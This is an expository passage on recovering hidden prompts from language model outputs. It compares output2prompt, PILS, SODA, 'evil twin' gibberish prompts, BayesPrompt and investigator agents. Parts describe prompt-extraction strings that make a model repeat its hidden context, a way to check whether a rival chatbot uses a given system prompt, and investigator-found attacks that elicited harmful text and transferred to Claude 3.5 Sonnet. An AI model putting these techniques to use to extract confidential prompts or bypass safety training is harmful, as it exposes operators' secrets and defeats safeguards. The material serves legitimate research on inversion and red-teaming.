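An observer who sees only text can still collect several outputs from the same prompt. The 2024 method output2prompt, by Zhang and colleagues, uses up to 64. In the comparison by Nazir and colleagues, it exactly recovered 17% of a set of coding prompts to Llama 2 Chat, while PILS recovered 60%. This is the most striking improvement they report, but the methods differed in data as well as design, because output2prompt was not given probabilities.

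On the same coding prompts, the best inverter that used a single list of probabilities recovered only 8%, less than output2prompt recovered from text. On a set of conversational prompts, the single list did better, with 7% against 1% for output2prompt. In principle, a full list identifies the prompt, while 64 samples usually leave some doubt and will rarely include a token with a probability of one in a million. The result for coding prompts must therefore reflect what the inverters could extract. It may be easier for an ordinary text model to infer a request for code from 64 attempts at the code than from 32,000 probabilities.

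Text has another advantage when the forward model changes. Nazir and colleagues applied inverters trained on Llama 2 Chat to Mistral 7B Instruct, a model from a different company. On held-out instructions, PILS, which uses output probabilities, scored 37.7 out of 100 for shared tokens, while output2prompt, which uses only text, scored 61.0. PILS had apparently learned patterns specific to Llama's probabilities. Someone who does not know which model produced an output may therefore recover less of the prompt from probabilities than from text, even though the probabilities contain more information.

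An observer who can add text to the hidden prompt may not need an inverter. Morris and colleagues tried 20 strings designed to make a model repeat what came before. The best string recovered 61.5% of the coding prompts exactly from the base version of Llama-2 7B, which has no chat training and tends to repeat its context. None of the strings recovered any prompt exactly from the chat version.

### Measuring recovery at each level of access

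Skapars and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of access levels, keeping the forward model and search method fixed and varying only the information available to the search. Their algorithm, SODA, requires the forward model's weights and the prompt's length. It starts with an equal blend of all tokens in the vocabulary at each position. It runs the blend through the model, measures the mismatch with the observed output, and uses gradients to shift the blend towards tokens that reduce the mismatch. After each step, it takes the token with the most weight at every position and stops if the resulting prompt's output matches the observed one. If it stays stuck for long enough, it restarts from a random blend.

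The test used TinyStories-33M, a very small model that writes children's stories, and 3,000 random prompts of one to three tokens. The search had 1,000 steps per prompt. These are the percentages of prompts that it recovered exactly:

| Observed at each output position | 1 output token | 10 output tokens | 100 output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.7 | 9.1 | 16.7 |
| Text and top logit | 1.6 | 26.1 | 69.0 |
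| Top 5 logits | 19.5 | 66.7 | 87.5 |
| Top 100 logits | 91.8 | 97.2 | 93.3 |
| All 50,257 logits | 99.9 | 98.0 | 94.1 |

With 100 tokens of output, knowing one extra number per token, the top logit, raises prompt recovery from 16.7% to 69.0%. The top 100 logits for a single output token also allow better recovery than the top five for each of 100 tokens.

It is tempting to read 16.7% as the share of prompts that 100 tokens of text determine. But combining these recovery rates with the shares of false matches, which the previous section mentioned, shows how the text-only searches ended (the last two columns are approximate):

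| Output tokens | Found the original | Found a different match | Found no match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 38% | 61% |
| 5 | 5.7% | 21% | 73% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 9% | 82% |
| 25 | 14.8% | 3% | 83% |
| 100 | 16.7% | 0% | 83% |

One token of output clearly does not determine the prompt, and more than a third of the searches ended with a wrong prompt that fitted it perfectly. With 100 tokens, no search ended that way. The 83% of searches that failed at that length found no prompt that fitted, even though the original would have, so these were failures of the search.

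This does not prove that 100 tokens of text have only one prompt. SODA looked only at prompts of the same length as the original, and a longer prompt might well produce the same text. With a capable chat model, one could paste in the text and ask the model to repeat it. The result also rests on the roughly 500 prompts that the search recovered, which may have been unusually easy to find. For the other 2,500, nobody knows whether a second short prompt would have matched.

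The search returned false matches in only one of the settings where it had access to logits. When it had only the top logit for a single output token, 78.6% of its matches were wrong. A standard 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant digits, so the logit and the identity of its token can distinguish perhaps $5 \times 10^{11}$ cases. There are about $10^{14}$ three-token prompts, so coincidences are expected. A second logit adds about seven more digits, and with it the false matches disappeared.

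### When the search is the problem

In the bottom row of the recovery table, where all logits are visible, recovery unexpectedly falls from 99.9% with one output token to 94.1% with a hundred. Extra observations can make the search harder by giving it a more complicated mismatch to reduce, but they can't make the prompt less determined, because an observer could always ignore them.

The same explanation fits the fall in recovery as prompts get longer. Skapars and colleagues gave SODA all the logits for one output token and up to 100,000 steps. For TinyStories-33M, it recovered every prompt of up to three tokens, 98.5% of five-token prompts, 86.7% of seven-token prompts and 13.6% of ten-token prompts. For the largest version of GPT-2, it recovered 0.3% of ten-token prompts. According to the theorem, the hidden state identifies a ten-token prompt just as surely as a three-token one, but each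 added token multiplies the number of candidates by 50,257. In a separate test with prompts of up to five tokens, SODA found no false matches, even when the researchers told it to look for the wrong length.

Even with the same data, recovery also depends heavily on the search method. SODA recovered 79.5% of random prompts of one to ten tokens, again using all logits for one output token. The next best published method recovered 19.7%, and a trained inverter 3.9%. Without the component that gradually pulls its weights back towards zero, SODA recovered only 20.0%. With 100 different starting points, SODA recovered some natural sentences of up to 17 tokens, well beyond the length at which single runs on random prompts mostly fail.

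SODA recovered only 3.6% of random prompts of one to ten tokens from 25 tokens of text, and Skapars and colleagues conclude that hiding the logits is an effective but incomplete way to keep a prompt secret. A better search method may remove some of that protection, but it will not remove the part that comes from real ambiguity about which prompt produced the text.

### Testing a known prompt

Sometimes the observer already has a candidate prompt. For example, a company may suspect that a competitor's chatbot uses the company's own system prompt, and want only to check whether it does.

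This removes the need to search. The method of Skapars and colleagues takes about 12 seconds to run 1,000 steps on a seven-token prompt to TinyStories-33M, so checking one candidate takes roughly a hundredth of a second. Checking all seven-token prompts at that rate would take over $10^{23}$ years. Finding a long system prompt by trial and error is therefore infeasible, but checking a proposed one is no harder than checking any other text of the same length.

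Answering a yes/no question also requires much less information than identifying one prompt among $10^{47}$. Suppose the company's prompt produces the answer "Bogotá" 84% of the time on some question, and the only alternative does so 57% of the time. If the company's prompt is in use, 30 samples will typically favour it by about 150 to 1. In practice the company does not know the alternative, but it can run its own prompt on the same forward model, put the same questions to both systems, and test whether the two sets of answers could plausibly come from the same distribution.

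A clear difference would show that the competitor is not using that exact prompt, provided the model and its settings are the same. If there is no difference, the competitor may be using the prompt, a paraphrase of it, or a prompt that differs only in rules the questions never triggered. The company can reduce this last doubt by asking about the most unusual instructions in its prompt.

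## Unreadable prompts that act like the original

A search that selects prompts only for how likely they make an output doesn't favor readable text. It often returns gibberish that can work surprisingly well. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) call such a string an "evil twin" because people can't read it but the model responds to it much as it does to the original prompt. For example, the twin of "Describe the star formation process." is "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect". By their measure, the twin's outputs are closer to the original's than those of a readable alternative, "What leads to the creation of new stars?"

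### How the search works

Melamed and colleagues first run the original prompt $x$ 100 times and collect the outputs, which they call documents. They then look for another prompt $x'$ whose distribution of outputs is as close as possible to that of $x$. They measure the gap with KL divergence:

$$d_{\mathrm{KL}}(x \,\|\, x') = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y \mid x')\big].$$

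To compute the divergence, one draws many outputs from the original prompt and averages the logarithm of the ratio of each output's probability under the original to its probability under the candidate. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and a gap of $k$ nats corresponds to a probability ratio of $e^k$. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

Nobody can average over every possible document, so Melamed and colleagues average over their sample:

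$$\hat d_{\mathrm{KL}}(x \,\|\, x') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\log P(y_i \mid x) - \log P(y_i \mid x')\big].$$

Computing the first term requires knowing $x$, but the term does not depend on $x'$, so it does not affect the ranking of candidates. The candidate with the lowest estimated divergence is therefore the one with the highest $\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x')$, which is the prompt that makes the observed documents most likely. Finding it is maximum-likelihood estimation and requires only the documents and the forward model.

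The search algorithm, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, comes from research on attacks that make chat models ignore their safety training. It starts from a string of fixed length, uses gradients to list promising replacements for each token, tries some of them, keeps the best and repeats. A "cold" start uses an arbitrary first string. For a "warm" start, GPT-4 generates five prompts that could have produced the documents, and the search starts from one chosen at random.

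### Results on 100 instructions

The main test used Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model, and 100 prompts from Alpaca, a collection of instructions. The warm-started search ended with a lower divergence than GPT-4's readable guess on 92% of the prompts. The cold-started search, which had no hint from GPT-4, did so on 54%.

The 92% is less surprising than it sounds. The search begins at a guess from GPT-4 and looks for changes that make the documents more likely, so it ought to end up ahead. How far ahead varies a great deal (divergences in nats):

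| Original prompt | GPT-4's guess | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the star formation process. | 16.3 | 4.4 |
| Create a data model for a driver on a car-sharing platform | 15.9 | 1.6 |
| Compare and contrast active listening and regular listening. | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Explain the meaning of "I see not the waves but the hand of God". | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| I started eating healthier. | 41.8 | 23.9 |

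For the line about the waves, the search returned GPT-4's readable guess unchanged. For "I started eating healthier", it improved on a very poor guess but found nothing close enough to call a twin.

GPT-4's guesses also vary a lot. For "When were atomic weapons first used?", one guess, about the bombing of Hiroshima, scored 28.3, while another, about the first use of atomic weapons, scored 6.3. The cold-started gibberish for the same prompt scored 7.5. Comparing each twin with one randomly chosen guess therefore understates how well readable prompts can do. A fairer comparison would use whichever of the five guesses makes the documents most likely.

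Still, finding a twin does not always require a good starting point. For "Describe the definition of artificial intelligence in one sentence", the cold start reached 3.7 nats, while three readable guesses from GPT-4 all scored above 10. The cold-start string includes traces of the original, "artific" and a fragment of "define", but also the unrelated word "Spanish".

### Similar but not identical

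The paper's abstract claims that twins "provably elicit similar behavior", but the paper supports this with measurements rather than a proof. Whether 4 nats counts as similar depends on the purpose.

A divergence of 4 nats means that the log of the probability ratio averages 4 per document, or a factor of about 55 in favour of the original. Suppose someone has the forward model and knows that the prompt was either the original or its twin. If it was the original, three outputs will typically favour it by about 160,000 to 1. Some outputs will give little evidence, but a handful should be enough to tell which prompt was used. The readable question about new stars has a divergence of 16.3 nats, so a single output typically favours the original over it by about 12 million to 1.

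Melamed and colleagues chose KL divergence partly because it bounds total variation distance, which is more intuitive. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. By Pinsker's inequality, it is at most $\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. At 4.4 nats this bound is 1.48, but total variation can never exceed 1, so the inequality guarantees nothing here. The bound is informative only below 2 nats.

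Over a 100-token document, the same divergence of 4 nats is 0.04 nats per token, so the original prompt makes each token only about 4% more probable on average. Someone reading the two sets of outputs side by side might well notice no difference.

As an earlier section explained, two different prompts almost surely lead to different next-token probabilities, so no twin should reach a divergence of exactly zero. With enough documents, the original prompt is the maximum-likelihood solution. In the star example, the original's log-likelihood over 100 documents exceeds its twin's by about 440 nats (4.4 per document), a likelihood ratio of roughly $10^{191}$, so the search returned the twin only because it never tried the original.

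Evil twins are a problem of stability more than of strict uniqueness, because two prompts with almost nothing in common can have fairly close output distributions. A search can therefore nearly match the outputs while remaining far from the original prompt.

When the observer has only one output, however, the prompt that makes that text most likely need not be the prompt that somebody used. Nando Tezoh and colleagues searched for prompts that lead to a single short answer, and many of the garbled strings they found made the answer more probable than the real question did.

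### Do twins work on other models?

In the version published in 2024, Melamed and colleagues gave 100 of Vicuna's warm-started twins to other models. GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 3 according to how well it answered the original prompt. Vicuna-7B got the top rating on 71 of the 100, compared with 75 for Gemini Pro, 63 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 62 for GPT-4, 54 for Claude 3 Sonnet and 36 for Claude 3 Haiku. These models date from 2023 and early 2024, and later ones may respond differently to garbled text.

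The rating is a much weaker test than KL divergence. An answer to "What leads to the creation of new stars?" would probably earn the top rating as a description of star formation, even though that question is 16.3 nats from the original on Vicuna. A person who saw "cation of stars efect" might also guess that it has to do with the creation of stars. The test shows that a string found on one model often conveys the topic and the task to another, but not that the string and the original have nearly the same output distribution on that second model.

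A second test did use KL divergence, on the Pythia models, which share their training data and differ only in size. All the searches used cold starts. Prompts found on the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, averaged 13.3 nats on that model and 28.5 on the one with 6.9 billion. Prompts found on the larger model averaged 19.7 nats there and 18.0 on the smallest. On the smallest model, prompts from the larger one were therefore nearly 5 nats worse on average than prompts found there directly, although Melamed and colleagues conclude that prompts transfer very well from large models to small ones.

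### What the strings contain

Parts of these random-looking twins are not random. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) set a stricter target on a narrower task. They recorded how a model continued each of a set of Wikipedia passages under greedy decoding, then searched for ten-token strings that led to exactly the same continuation. Their main results concern 208 such strings for Pythia-6.9B. The original passages averaged 39 tokens and the continuations 8.

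These strings produce the same text as the original prompt, word for word, but only for one short continuation. One original ends with "Robert Humanick of Slant Magazine wrote" and an opening quotation mark, and the model continues, "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing." The twin begins "pulls proper Ryan SP 184 critics" and also ends with an opening quotation mark. It correctly answers the functional question. For the historical question, it suggests that the passage was about critics, but it omits the reviewer's name and the magazine, and "Ryan" is wrong.

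The researchers deleted tokens one at a time, as long as the continuation stayed the same. They could remove roughly 20% of the tokens, including "proper" and "SP 184" in the film example. They think many of these removable tokens are there only because the search has to fill ten places. They could almost never remove the last token. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens within a twin never occur in the training data, but the last token and the first word of the continuation form pairs about as common as those in ordinary text.

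They then replaced each remaining token with each of the 10,000 most frequent tokens in the training data. An average of 303 replacements per token left the continuation unchanged, but the median was only 15. Some tokens are fillers that hundreds of unrelated tokens can replace, while others are closer to keywords and have only a few substitutes, often with a related meaning, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". With about eight tokens left per string, the average implies that a twin has, on average, more than two thousand neighbours that differ by one token and produce the same text.

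Some replacements changed the continuation in a sensible way. In one string, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada". To see how general this was, Rakotonirina and colleagues examined cases where a replacement changed a single word of the continuation. They found a weak tendency, with the replacement closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one 59% of the time, compared with 48% for the token it replaced.

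Ordinary prompts have a good deal in common with twins. The researchers could delete an average of 61% of the tokens in the original passages without changing the continuation. One passage mentions an appeal "to the Government for additional funding, a third", and the model continues "of which would come from the Treasury." Deleting the words "the Government for" does not change that continuation.

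The evidence is less clear for chat models. Rakotonirina and colleagues could shorten only 27% of the twins in the one instruction-tuned model they tested, against 73% for Pythia-6.9B. In the earlier work on evil twins, replacing a token with a placeholder for unknown words usually changed the output distribution more for twins than for ordinary prompts, which suggests that few of a twin's tokens have no effect. The studies probably disagree partly because they use different measures. KL divergence changes with any shift in the probabilities, while a greedy continuation changes only if a different token becomes the most probable. The placeholder is also only one of thousands of possible replacements.

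### Twins inside the model

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, repeated the search on 17 open models with up to about 3 billion parameters. They started with 1,200 prompts per model and kept the strings that came within 10 nats of the original. Depending on the model, between 532 and 1,156 of these prompts had such a string. The threshold is generous, since 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000 in probability per output.

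A token's influence can be measured by removing it and computing how far the output distribution moves. In the unreadable prompts tested this way, one token usually mattered far more than the rest. In the base models it was most often a punctuation mark, and nouns made up the largest share of the tokens overall. Ordinary prompts showed a similar pattern. In a model trained on children's stories, the prompt "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." has an unreadable twin that begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw". The final full stop is by far the most influential token in both.

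Twins rely more on tokens that are rare in the training data. The researchers suggest that the model has learned less about these tokens, which may give the search a stronger signal.

A simple classifier that uses only a few of the numbers in a hidden state can also tell twins from ordinary prompts with high accuracy. In the instruction-tuned models, the representations of a twin and its original are similar in the early layers, diverge in the middle ones and become similar again in the last few.

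### A model small enough to check every prompt

A real language model has too many possible prompts to try them all, so nobody knows how good the best one is or how many others come close. *Why Is Prompting Hard?* (Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by studying predictors of coin flips, where a prompt is a short string of heads and tails and a computer can test every one.

In one experiment, every training sequence comes from one of two coins, chosen with equal probability. One lands heads 20% of the time and the other 70%. The task is to find the prompt that best makes the predictor behave like the 70% coin. After a prompt with $h$ heads and $t$ tails, an ideal predictor gives the 70% coin a probability of

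$$w = \frac{1}{1 + (0.2/0.7)^h\,(0.8/0.3)^t},$$

and it predicts heads on the next flip with probability $0.2(1-w) + 0.7w$. For prompts of up to five flips, some of the results are:

| Prompt | Number of such prompts | Predicted probability of heads |
|---|---|---|
| 5 heads | 1 | 0.699 |
| 4 heads | 1 | 0.697 |
| 4 heads, 1 tail | 5 | 0.691 |
| 3 heads, 2 tails | 10 | 0.629 |

The best prompt is five heads, even though a 70% coin would typically give three or four in five flips, because five heads are stronger evidence against the 20% coin. Wenliang and colleagues remark that the best prompt for a language model might similarly look like gibberish, because it suits what the model learned in training rather than what a person would expect. Their experiments do not test this directly.

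The formula depends only on the number of heads and tails, so their order makes no difference. Suppose the prompt is four heads and one tail, with the tail in fourth place. The four other orderings give exactly the same output distribution, so no amount of output from the ideal predictor can show which of the five was used. A trained transformer might not give all five exactly the same distribution, but since the order of flips carries no information in the training data, good training should make the differences very small.

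Close competitors are common too, which makes the best prompt hard to identify from data. Of the 62 possible prompts of up to five flips, seven come within 0.01 of the target of 0.7. Wenliang and colleagues derive the probability that the prompt that best fits a sample of single flips is actually the best prompt. Their formula gives about 65% for a sample of 10 flips, 55% for 100 and 68% for 10,000. Two searchers with different samples may therefore settle on different prompts, even if both search perfectly.

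Ties also occur in a task where order matters. The researchers trained predictors on records of players of varying skill choosing repeatedly between two slot machines. Each prompt consisted of eight choices and their outcomes, so there were 65,536 possible prompts. The aim was to make the predictor play as well as possible. Four prompts tied for the best result, and all four did better than records of an expert's play used as prompts.

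Wenliang and colleagues stress that coin flips drastically simplify language, but they found a similar difficulty with real text. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for many prompts that should lead to positive or negative film reviews, and scored each prompt by how well GPT-2 and Gemma 3 predicted real reviews when given it. With a sample of 250 reviews, the top-scoring prompt was seldom the best on the full collection. It took about 1,700 reviews to identify that best prompt half the time, even though the search only had to choose from a fixed list.

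## Using a prior to choose among the candidates

The usual remedy for an ill-posed problem is regularisation, which means adding an assumption about what the solution is like and using it to rank the solutions that fit the data.

Take the earlier problem of finding the slope of a curve that one knows only approximately. One can often assume that the true slope varies smoothly, and then look for the slope $x$ that minimises

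$$\text{misfit}(F(x), y) + \lambda R(x),$$

where $R(x)$ is large for jagged slopes and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much smoothness counts. With $\lambda = 0$, nothing stops a tiny ripple in the curve from distorting the slope. With a very large $\lambda$, the result is a smooth slope that has little to do with the measurements.

For prompts, the misfit is $-\log P(y \mid x)$ and $R(x)$ is $-\log P(x)$. With $\lambda = 1$, minimising the sum is the same as maximising $P(y \mid x)\,P(x)$, the numerator of Bayes' rule. The prior $P(x)$ is usually the probability that a language model assigns to the prompt's text, which researchers call the prompt's fluency. Fluency is only a stand-in for the ideal prior, which would measure how often people send a string to a chatbot rather than how probable it is as text.

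When many prompts fit the output about equally well, even a mild preference can settle the choice. In coin-flip experiments, Wenliang and colleagues found that allowing longer prompts enlarged the group that was almost as good as the best one.

### One best prompt or a sample of many

Maximising $P(y \mid x)\,P(x)$ gives the most probable prompt. In the earlier Bogotá example, that was "What is the capital of Colombia?", with a posterior probability of 0.54. "Name the capital city of Colombia" had 0.32, so the probability that the prompt asked for the capital in one of these two wordings was 0.86. Someone can estimate these probabilities from a hundred prompts drawn from the posterior, but not from the most probable prompt alone.

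The two approaches also treat unused details differently. Suppose an observer has only a shop chatbot's replies about opening hours and wants its system prompt. The most probable system prompt will tend to have no refund rule, because every additional sentence makes the text less probable and the replies are no evidence for such a rule. Prompts drawn from the posterior will contain a refund rule about as often as such system prompts generally do, but its terms will be made up. The absence of a refund rule from the most probable prompt is therefore only weak evidence about whether the original had one, as is the presence of a rule in a single sampled prompt.

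### BayesPrompt

BayesPrompt, a method by Nando Tezoh and colleagues, adds the prior that they say other searches neglect. Given a short answer $a$, it samples questions $q$ from the posterior, using a language model for both the likelihood $P(a \mid q)$ and the prior $P(q)$.

Computing the posterior directly would require a sum over all possible questions. The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm avoids this sum because it uses only the ratio of two posteriors, in which the sum cancels. It starts from some question $q$, proposes an edited version $q'$, and moves to $q'$ with probability

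$$\alpha = \min\left(1,\; \frac{P(a \mid q')\,P(q')\,Q(q \mid q')}{P(a \mid q)\,P(q)\,Q(q' \mid q)}\right).$$

If it rejects the edit, it stays at $q$ and tries another. $Q(q' \mid q)$ is the probability of proposing $q'$ from $q$, and the two $Q$ factors correct for edits that are easier to propose than to undo.

In the Bogotá example, the prior times the probability of the answer is 0.045 for "Largest city in Colombia?" and 0.450 for "What is the capital of Colombia?". If the algorithm proposes moves in both directions equally often, it always accepts a move from the first question to the second but accepts a move back only one time in ten. In the long run it therefore spends ten times as long at the question about the capital, which is ten times as probable given the answer.

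BayesPrompt replaces one or two tokens in 60% of its edits, inserts one in 20% and deletes one in 20%. It draws each new token from a language model so that the token fits the words before it or, in another version, the words after it and the answer. BayesPrompt keeps only the last question from each run.

In theory the starting point stops mattering after enough steps, but a run that starts from gibberish might take far too long to reach a sensible question. BayesPrompt therefore starts from a question written by a reverse language model, which generates text from right to left. Developers train such a model like any other, except that they reverse the order of the tokens, so it learns the probability of each token given those that follow. Nothing is lost in principle, because one can factor the probability of a text in either direction:

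$$P(q) = \prod_{i} P(q_i \mid q_1, \dots, q_{i-1}) = \prod_{i} P(q_i \mid q_{i+1}, \dots, q_n).$$

Given an answer, the reverse model writes a question in front of it, last word first.

### Results on 371 questions

The forward model was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about a billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned it on the training questions of NQ-Open, a collection of factual questions with short answers, and made the reverse model by fine-tuning a copy on the same data backwards. They then tried to recover questions from 371 test-set answers.

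One experiment compared BayesPrompt with three searches that started from random strings of ten tokens. The first was Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the algorithm behind the evil twins. The second added the prior to that algorithm's objective, and the third used gradient descent on the numerical representations of tokens. A language model judged which of the four recovered questions would most naturally lead to the answer. BayesPrompt won 329 times, gradient descent 23 times, Greedy Coordinate Gradient 13 times, and Greedy Coordinate Gradient with the prior 6 times.

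Most of that margin reflects readability. The judge's instructions told it to consider naturalness and non-English characters, and the rival questions were mostly gibberish.

The version of Greedy Coordinate Gradient with the prior is the most informative rival, because it won least often even though the prior is supposed to prevent gibberish. For the answer "Roger Federer", it produced "pua Federawre yakkenpreuddel". The original questions were far more fluent than its strings and made the answers about as probable, so they would generally have scored better on its objective, but the search didn't find them or anything like them. Gibberish can be the best solution when the objective has no prior, but a search can also return gibberish because it fails to find a better solution.

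When the researchers started this version from the reverse model's questions instead, its results became broadly comparable to BayesPrompt's, although BayesPrompt still came somewhat closer to the original questions in fluency and the probability of the answer. Much of the improvement over random-start searches therefore seems to come from the reverse model. The 329 wins don't include comparisons with this stronger version.

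### Readable questions that miss

Readability is weak evidence that a question is the original. In one example, the original question was who has won the most Wimbledon singles titles, and BayesPrompt's version is "who won the world's best men's player award in 2018 tennis wikipedia page". The model answers "Roger Federer" to this version, so it is a correct answer to the functional question, but the original doesn't mention an award or 2018.

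Some errors are unavoidable. "Sebastian Vettel" is the listed answer to two of the original questions, one about the 2018 French Grand Prix and one about the youngest Formula 1 champion. An inverter that receives only the name and always returns its top-ranked question must get at least one of them wrong.

Other recovered questions also fail the functional test. The paper prints an answer beside each recovered question, apparently the one the model gave. When the target was the two sides in the First World War, BayesPrompt produced "was the and fought in ww1 together too?", and the answer was "France". In nine further examples from the appendix, none of BayesPrompt's questions led to the target answer. When the target was the date Texas joined the United States, the question was "when did the t book first be around" and the answer was "around 1960".

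A model this small may also give the wrong answer to many of the original questions. Even a correct sample from the posterior may not have the target as its most probable answer. A vague question that starts with "when did" makes any particular date more likely than a question about tennis does, and there are so many vague questions that together they can hold a lot of posterior probability, even if each explains the answer poorly. It therefore makes sense for an inquirer who needs a working prompt to sample from the posterior, run the sampled prompts, and discard those that fail.

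The runs may also not have settled. BayesPrompt accepted only about 2% of its proposed edits. Nando Tezoh and colleagues take this as a sign that the runs began in a region of high probability, but a run stuck at a mediocre question would also reject most edits. They also report that the two ways of drawing new tokens reached the same average value of $P(a \mid q)\,P(q)$, but both versions started from the reverse model. The agreement would be stronger evidence that the runs had settled if they had started from very different questions.

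### Trained inverters have a prior too

An inverter trained on examples has a prior even if nobody writes one down. Suppose a researcher draws prompts from a collection in which prompt $x$ has probability $P_{\text{train}}(x)$, runs each through the forward model, and trains an inverter to predict the prompt from the output. The inverter that does best on average at this task assigns prompts the probabilities

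$$\frac{P(y \mid x)\,P_{\text{train}}(x)}{\sum_{x'} P(y \mid x')\,P_{\text{train}}(x')}.$$

This is the posterior, with the training collection as the prior. A real inverter only approximates it, and has no reliable guidance about prompts unlike those in the collection. In *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) object that such inverters need many output-prompt pairs and that their performance is often unstable on other kinds of prompt. For their own inverter, they reuse the forward model to write the prompt and train only a component that encodes the output, which they say cuts the data needed for comparable results by 80%. They still train it on 15,000 prompts per collection and test it on prompts from the same collection.

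An optional further step combines a learned posterior with a direct check. The forward model rewrites the output in several ways, the inverter proposes a prompt for each version, and the software keeps the prompt under which the forward model assigns the original output the highest probability. The training data thus determine which candidates are available to choose from.

Previous-token prediction (PTP) is meant to need no collection of prompts for most of its training. Suhail and colleagues have Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, generate up to 256 tokens from each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary. They reverse the resulting texts and train a new model on them from scratch to predict the previous token. One pass over the vocabulary produces about 38 million tokens in about an hour on one A100 processor. They generate fresh text for every pass.

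They then fine-tune this reverse model on 400 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with chatbots, and the forward model's responses to them. To invert a response, they feed it to the reverse model backwards and let the model generate the prompt.

PTP uses no outside data in its main stage so that the inverter will learn the forward model's behaviour rather than the patterns of a dataset. But any inverter that favours some prompts over others has a prior. At this stage, PTP's prior is the kind of text the forward model generates from an arbitrary starting token. This is a reasonable guess at what text looks like but a poor guide to what people type into a chatbot.

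The fine-tuning prompts help to correct this. Suhail and colleagues say that this stage mainly improves formatting, and they show that the inverter learns very little from 400 prompts without the synthetic text. But the choice of prompts evidently matters. Fine-tuning on 30,000 prompts from a different collection gave a BLEU score (a measure of wording) of about 26 out of 100 on ShareGPT, compared with 41 for the base model and 63 for the chat model after fine-tuning on 400 ShareGPT prompts.

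Because PTP generates prompts token by token, one can sample it repeatedly. For the response about competitors' prices in the first section, all seven sampled prompts mention pricing strategies, but only three mention reaching out to competitors, as the original prompt did. These counts are only a rough guide to the posterior, since common sampling settings favour the likelier tokens. Unlike a single prompt, though, they show which parts of a recovered prompt the inverter assigns less probability to.

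### Investigator agents

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, train inverters to find prompts that make a model produce some specified text, such as a harmful statement. They call such an inverter an investigator. If $p_\theta(x \mid y)$ is the probability that the investigator proposes prompt $x$ for the output $y$, and $p_m$ is the forward model, training maximises the average of

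$$\log p_m(y \mid x) + \beta_2 \log p_m(x) - \beta_1 \log p_\theta(x \mid y)$$

over outputs and the investigator's proposals. The first term rewards prompts that make the output likely, and the second rewards fluency. The last rewards variety, because it is large when the investigator spreads its probability over many prompts.

If both weights are 1, the best investigator is exactly the posterior. The product $p_m(y \mid x)\,p_m(x)$ equals the posterior times $p_m(y)$, so for a given output, the average is $\log p_m(y)$ minus the KL divergence of the investigator from the posterior. Since $p_m(y)$ doesn't depend on the investigator, the average is highest when the divergence is zero.

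Nando Tezoh and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, no earlier work treats prompt learning as sampling, but this objective from February 2025 comes very close. *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning* (2022) had also combined a fluency term with random noise in the search, which made the prompts more varied without hurting their overall performance.

In the experiment where they knew the original prompts, however, Li and colleagues did not set both weights to 1. They took 64-token passages from the web, let Llama-3.1 8B continue them under greedy decoding, and trained an investigator with $\beta_1 = 0.6$ and $\beta_2 = 0.1$. With these weights, the ideal investigator would propose prompts in proportion to

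$$p_m(y \mid x)^{1.67}\; p_m(x)^{0.17}.$$

A prompt that is a million times less probable as text then loses only a factor of ten. This suits their purpose, since they wanted a prompt that works at least as well as the original, not the original itself. For the historical question, it would give far too much weight to strange prompts.

The researchers first trained the investigator on a million pairs of passages and continuations, which made it a learned posterior of the kind described above. They then trained it to prefer whichever of its own proposals made the output more probable. Once effectiveness dominated, many proposals turned into requests to repeat the text, such as "repeat after me" followed by the target. The entropy of its proposals, a measure of their variety, fell from 0.90 to 0.40.

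To restore variety, they trained more investigators in rounds, penalising prompts that investigators from earlier rounds were already likely to produce. One later strategy led naturally into the target. For the target "most inexhaustible source of magic", an investigator proposed "Famous quote from JK. Rowling: Words are our". Mixing the investigators from all four rounds raised the entropy to 1.43.

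The collection used in the first stage also affected which harmful prompts the investigators found. One investigator learned from WildChat, a collection of real users' prompts, and was then trained against Llama-3.1 8B. For 26% of the test behaviours, it found attacks that also worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Another investigator learned from UltraChat, a synthetic collection, instead. It still succeeded on every behaviour with Llama-3.1 8B, but none of its attacks worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Li and colleagues had suspected that WildChat might contain attacks written by people.

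### Does a fluency term help?

Published results on fluency seem to conflict. Melamed and colleagues found that a fluency penalty made their twins worse, Skapars and colleagues found that it made little difference, and BayesPrompt treats the prior as essential. But they used it for different purposes:

| Study | Observed output | Original prompts | Measure | Effect of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
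| Melamed and colleagues | 100 documents | Instructions | KL divergence | Worse on 70% of prompts |
| Skapars and colleagues | All logits for one token | Random tokens | Exact recovery | 79.5% to 75.3% |
| Skapars and colleagues | All logits for one token | Reddit comments | Exact recovery | 87.6% to 88.7% |
| Skapars and colleagues | All logits for one token | Children's stories | Exact recovery | 95.7% to 98.1% |
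| Nando Tezoh and colleagues | One short answer | Factual questions | Fluency and probability of the answer | Far more fluent, answer less probable |

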